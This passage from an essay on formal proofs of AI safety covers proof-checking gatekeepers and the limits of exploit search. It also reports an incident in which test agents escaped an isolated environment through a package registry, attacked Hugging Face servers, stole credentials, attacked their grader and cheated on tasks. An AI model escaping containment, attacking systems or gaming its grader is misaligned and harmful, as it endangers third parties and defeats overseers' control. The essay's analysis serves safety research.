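Large neural networks are also hard to analyse. One method calculates the range of values each part of a network can produce. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but this method treats the two copies of x as separate and gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors can build up through many layers until the ranges are too wide to be useful. Better methods keep track of some relationships between values, and researchers have used them to prove properties of simpler networks. Omohundro, replying to critics under Ammann's post, agrees that this kind of analysis is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the networks behind today's language models.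 He wants a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world that would let an action through only if it came with a valid proof.

The gatekeeper runs on hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Omohundro says that proofs about software are enough only if the attacker is limited to the intended digital channels. If the attacker can reach the machine itself, the proof needs a model of the physical device and of what the attacker can do to it.

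*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate within certain limits, and that the specification can require a system to stay within them. This seems a good answer. A wrong assumption about a door or a network connection is more likely to cause a failure than new physics is.

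Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole programme vaporware and asked for a demonstration. AI systems have since become far better at proving programs correct, so the objection that proofs take too much effort to write is much weaker than it was in early 2025. But better provers don't by themselves produce an accurate world model or a definition of harm.

### Why safety is harder to establish than a theorem

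In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents built on an unreleased model in an isolated environment. It had tested the environment beforehand, but according to Kang and Kim, the agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where they ran code on dozens of servers and collected login credentials. Three months later, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical papers.

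Kang and Kim argue that the systems behind both events worked in the same way. A model proposed candidates, which were attack programs in July and proofs in October, and a mechanical check showed which ones worked. The difference is in what people wanted to be true:

| Claim | What settles it | What a failed search shows |
|---|---|---|
| This program has an exploit | One working exploit | The program may still be unsafe |
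| This theorem has a proof | One proof that passes the check | The theorem may still be provable |

Mathematicians hope that a proof exists, and one finite file can establish that. People who run a computer system hope that no exploit exists, which is a claim about every input and every future step. Logicians label claims that something exists Σ1 and claims about all cases Π1, which are the symbols in the paper's title.

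A better AI model can find more exploits, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that a program is safe. To see why, suppose a procedure could correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Take any program M and write a new program that runs M in isolation and then, if M finishes, does something forbidden. The new program is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so the procedure would reveal whether M ever finishes. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program.

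Any automatic search that eventually gives up must therefore miss infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add a list of those exceptions and get a procedure that always finishes and correctly identifies every unsafe program, which is impossible.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and someone could in principle check every state. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary computer has billions of bits.

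None of this prevents people from proving that a particular program is safe. They usually look for an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. In the refrigerator proof, the invariant is that the deviation is at most 2 degrees. A proof like this is finite, so a search can find it and a kernel can check it. But the search may fail even if the program is safe, and some safe programs have no proof in a given formal system, for reasons related to Gödel's theorem. Kang and Kim conclude that developers should design systems containing AI agents in a way that lets them prove the systems safe before deploying them.

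The remaining risks are errors in the kernel, the axioms or the definitions, and a mismatch between the formal model and the deployed system. Proofs in mathematics carry all of these risks except the mismatch. According to Kang and Kim, the July tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the real registry could also be made to send its own requests. If someone had proved the environment safe on the same assumption, the proof would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

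### Narrower guarantees

A proof about one decision is much easier to get than a proof about everything an AI system will ever do. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people can demand a safety proof for each action an AI recommends, even if nobody understands how the AI works. The operator of a power grid could ask for a proof that, in the operator's own model, a proposed change overloads no line. This is proof-carrying code applied to decisions. If the AI can't supply a proof, the operator doesn't make the change.

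Omohundro suggests a similar safeguard for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and the machine would refuse to make any others. Engineers could prove that the machine's software follows the list, without formally defining what makes a sequence dangerous. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers would need its approval for any sequence not on the list.

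Developers can also prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the monitor for alignment contracts and the programs that grade AI systems. Kang and Kim report that in July the agents attacked the grader first, and OpenAI found that most of them had already cheated on their assigned task. A proof that a grader accepts only correct solutions would remove one way to earn rewards by cheating, though it would not make a model honest.

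Another benefit is a precise list of assumptions. David and colleagues' theorem applies only if the monitor's records describe every relevant action correctly, no action bypasses the monitor, and the records include every disclosure the contract is supposed to control. Different people can investigate each assumption, and a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. This is an improvement on a general assurance that a system is safe, although the list will omit any channel that its writers never considered.

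Such lists could help parties who don't trust each other. Ammann suggests that a company could prove to a rival or a government that it stayed below an agreed limit on computing power when it trained a model, without revealing other details. Anyone could check the proof, but it would rely on meter readings of the company's computing use. Both sides would first have to agree on who installs the meters and how to detect tampering.
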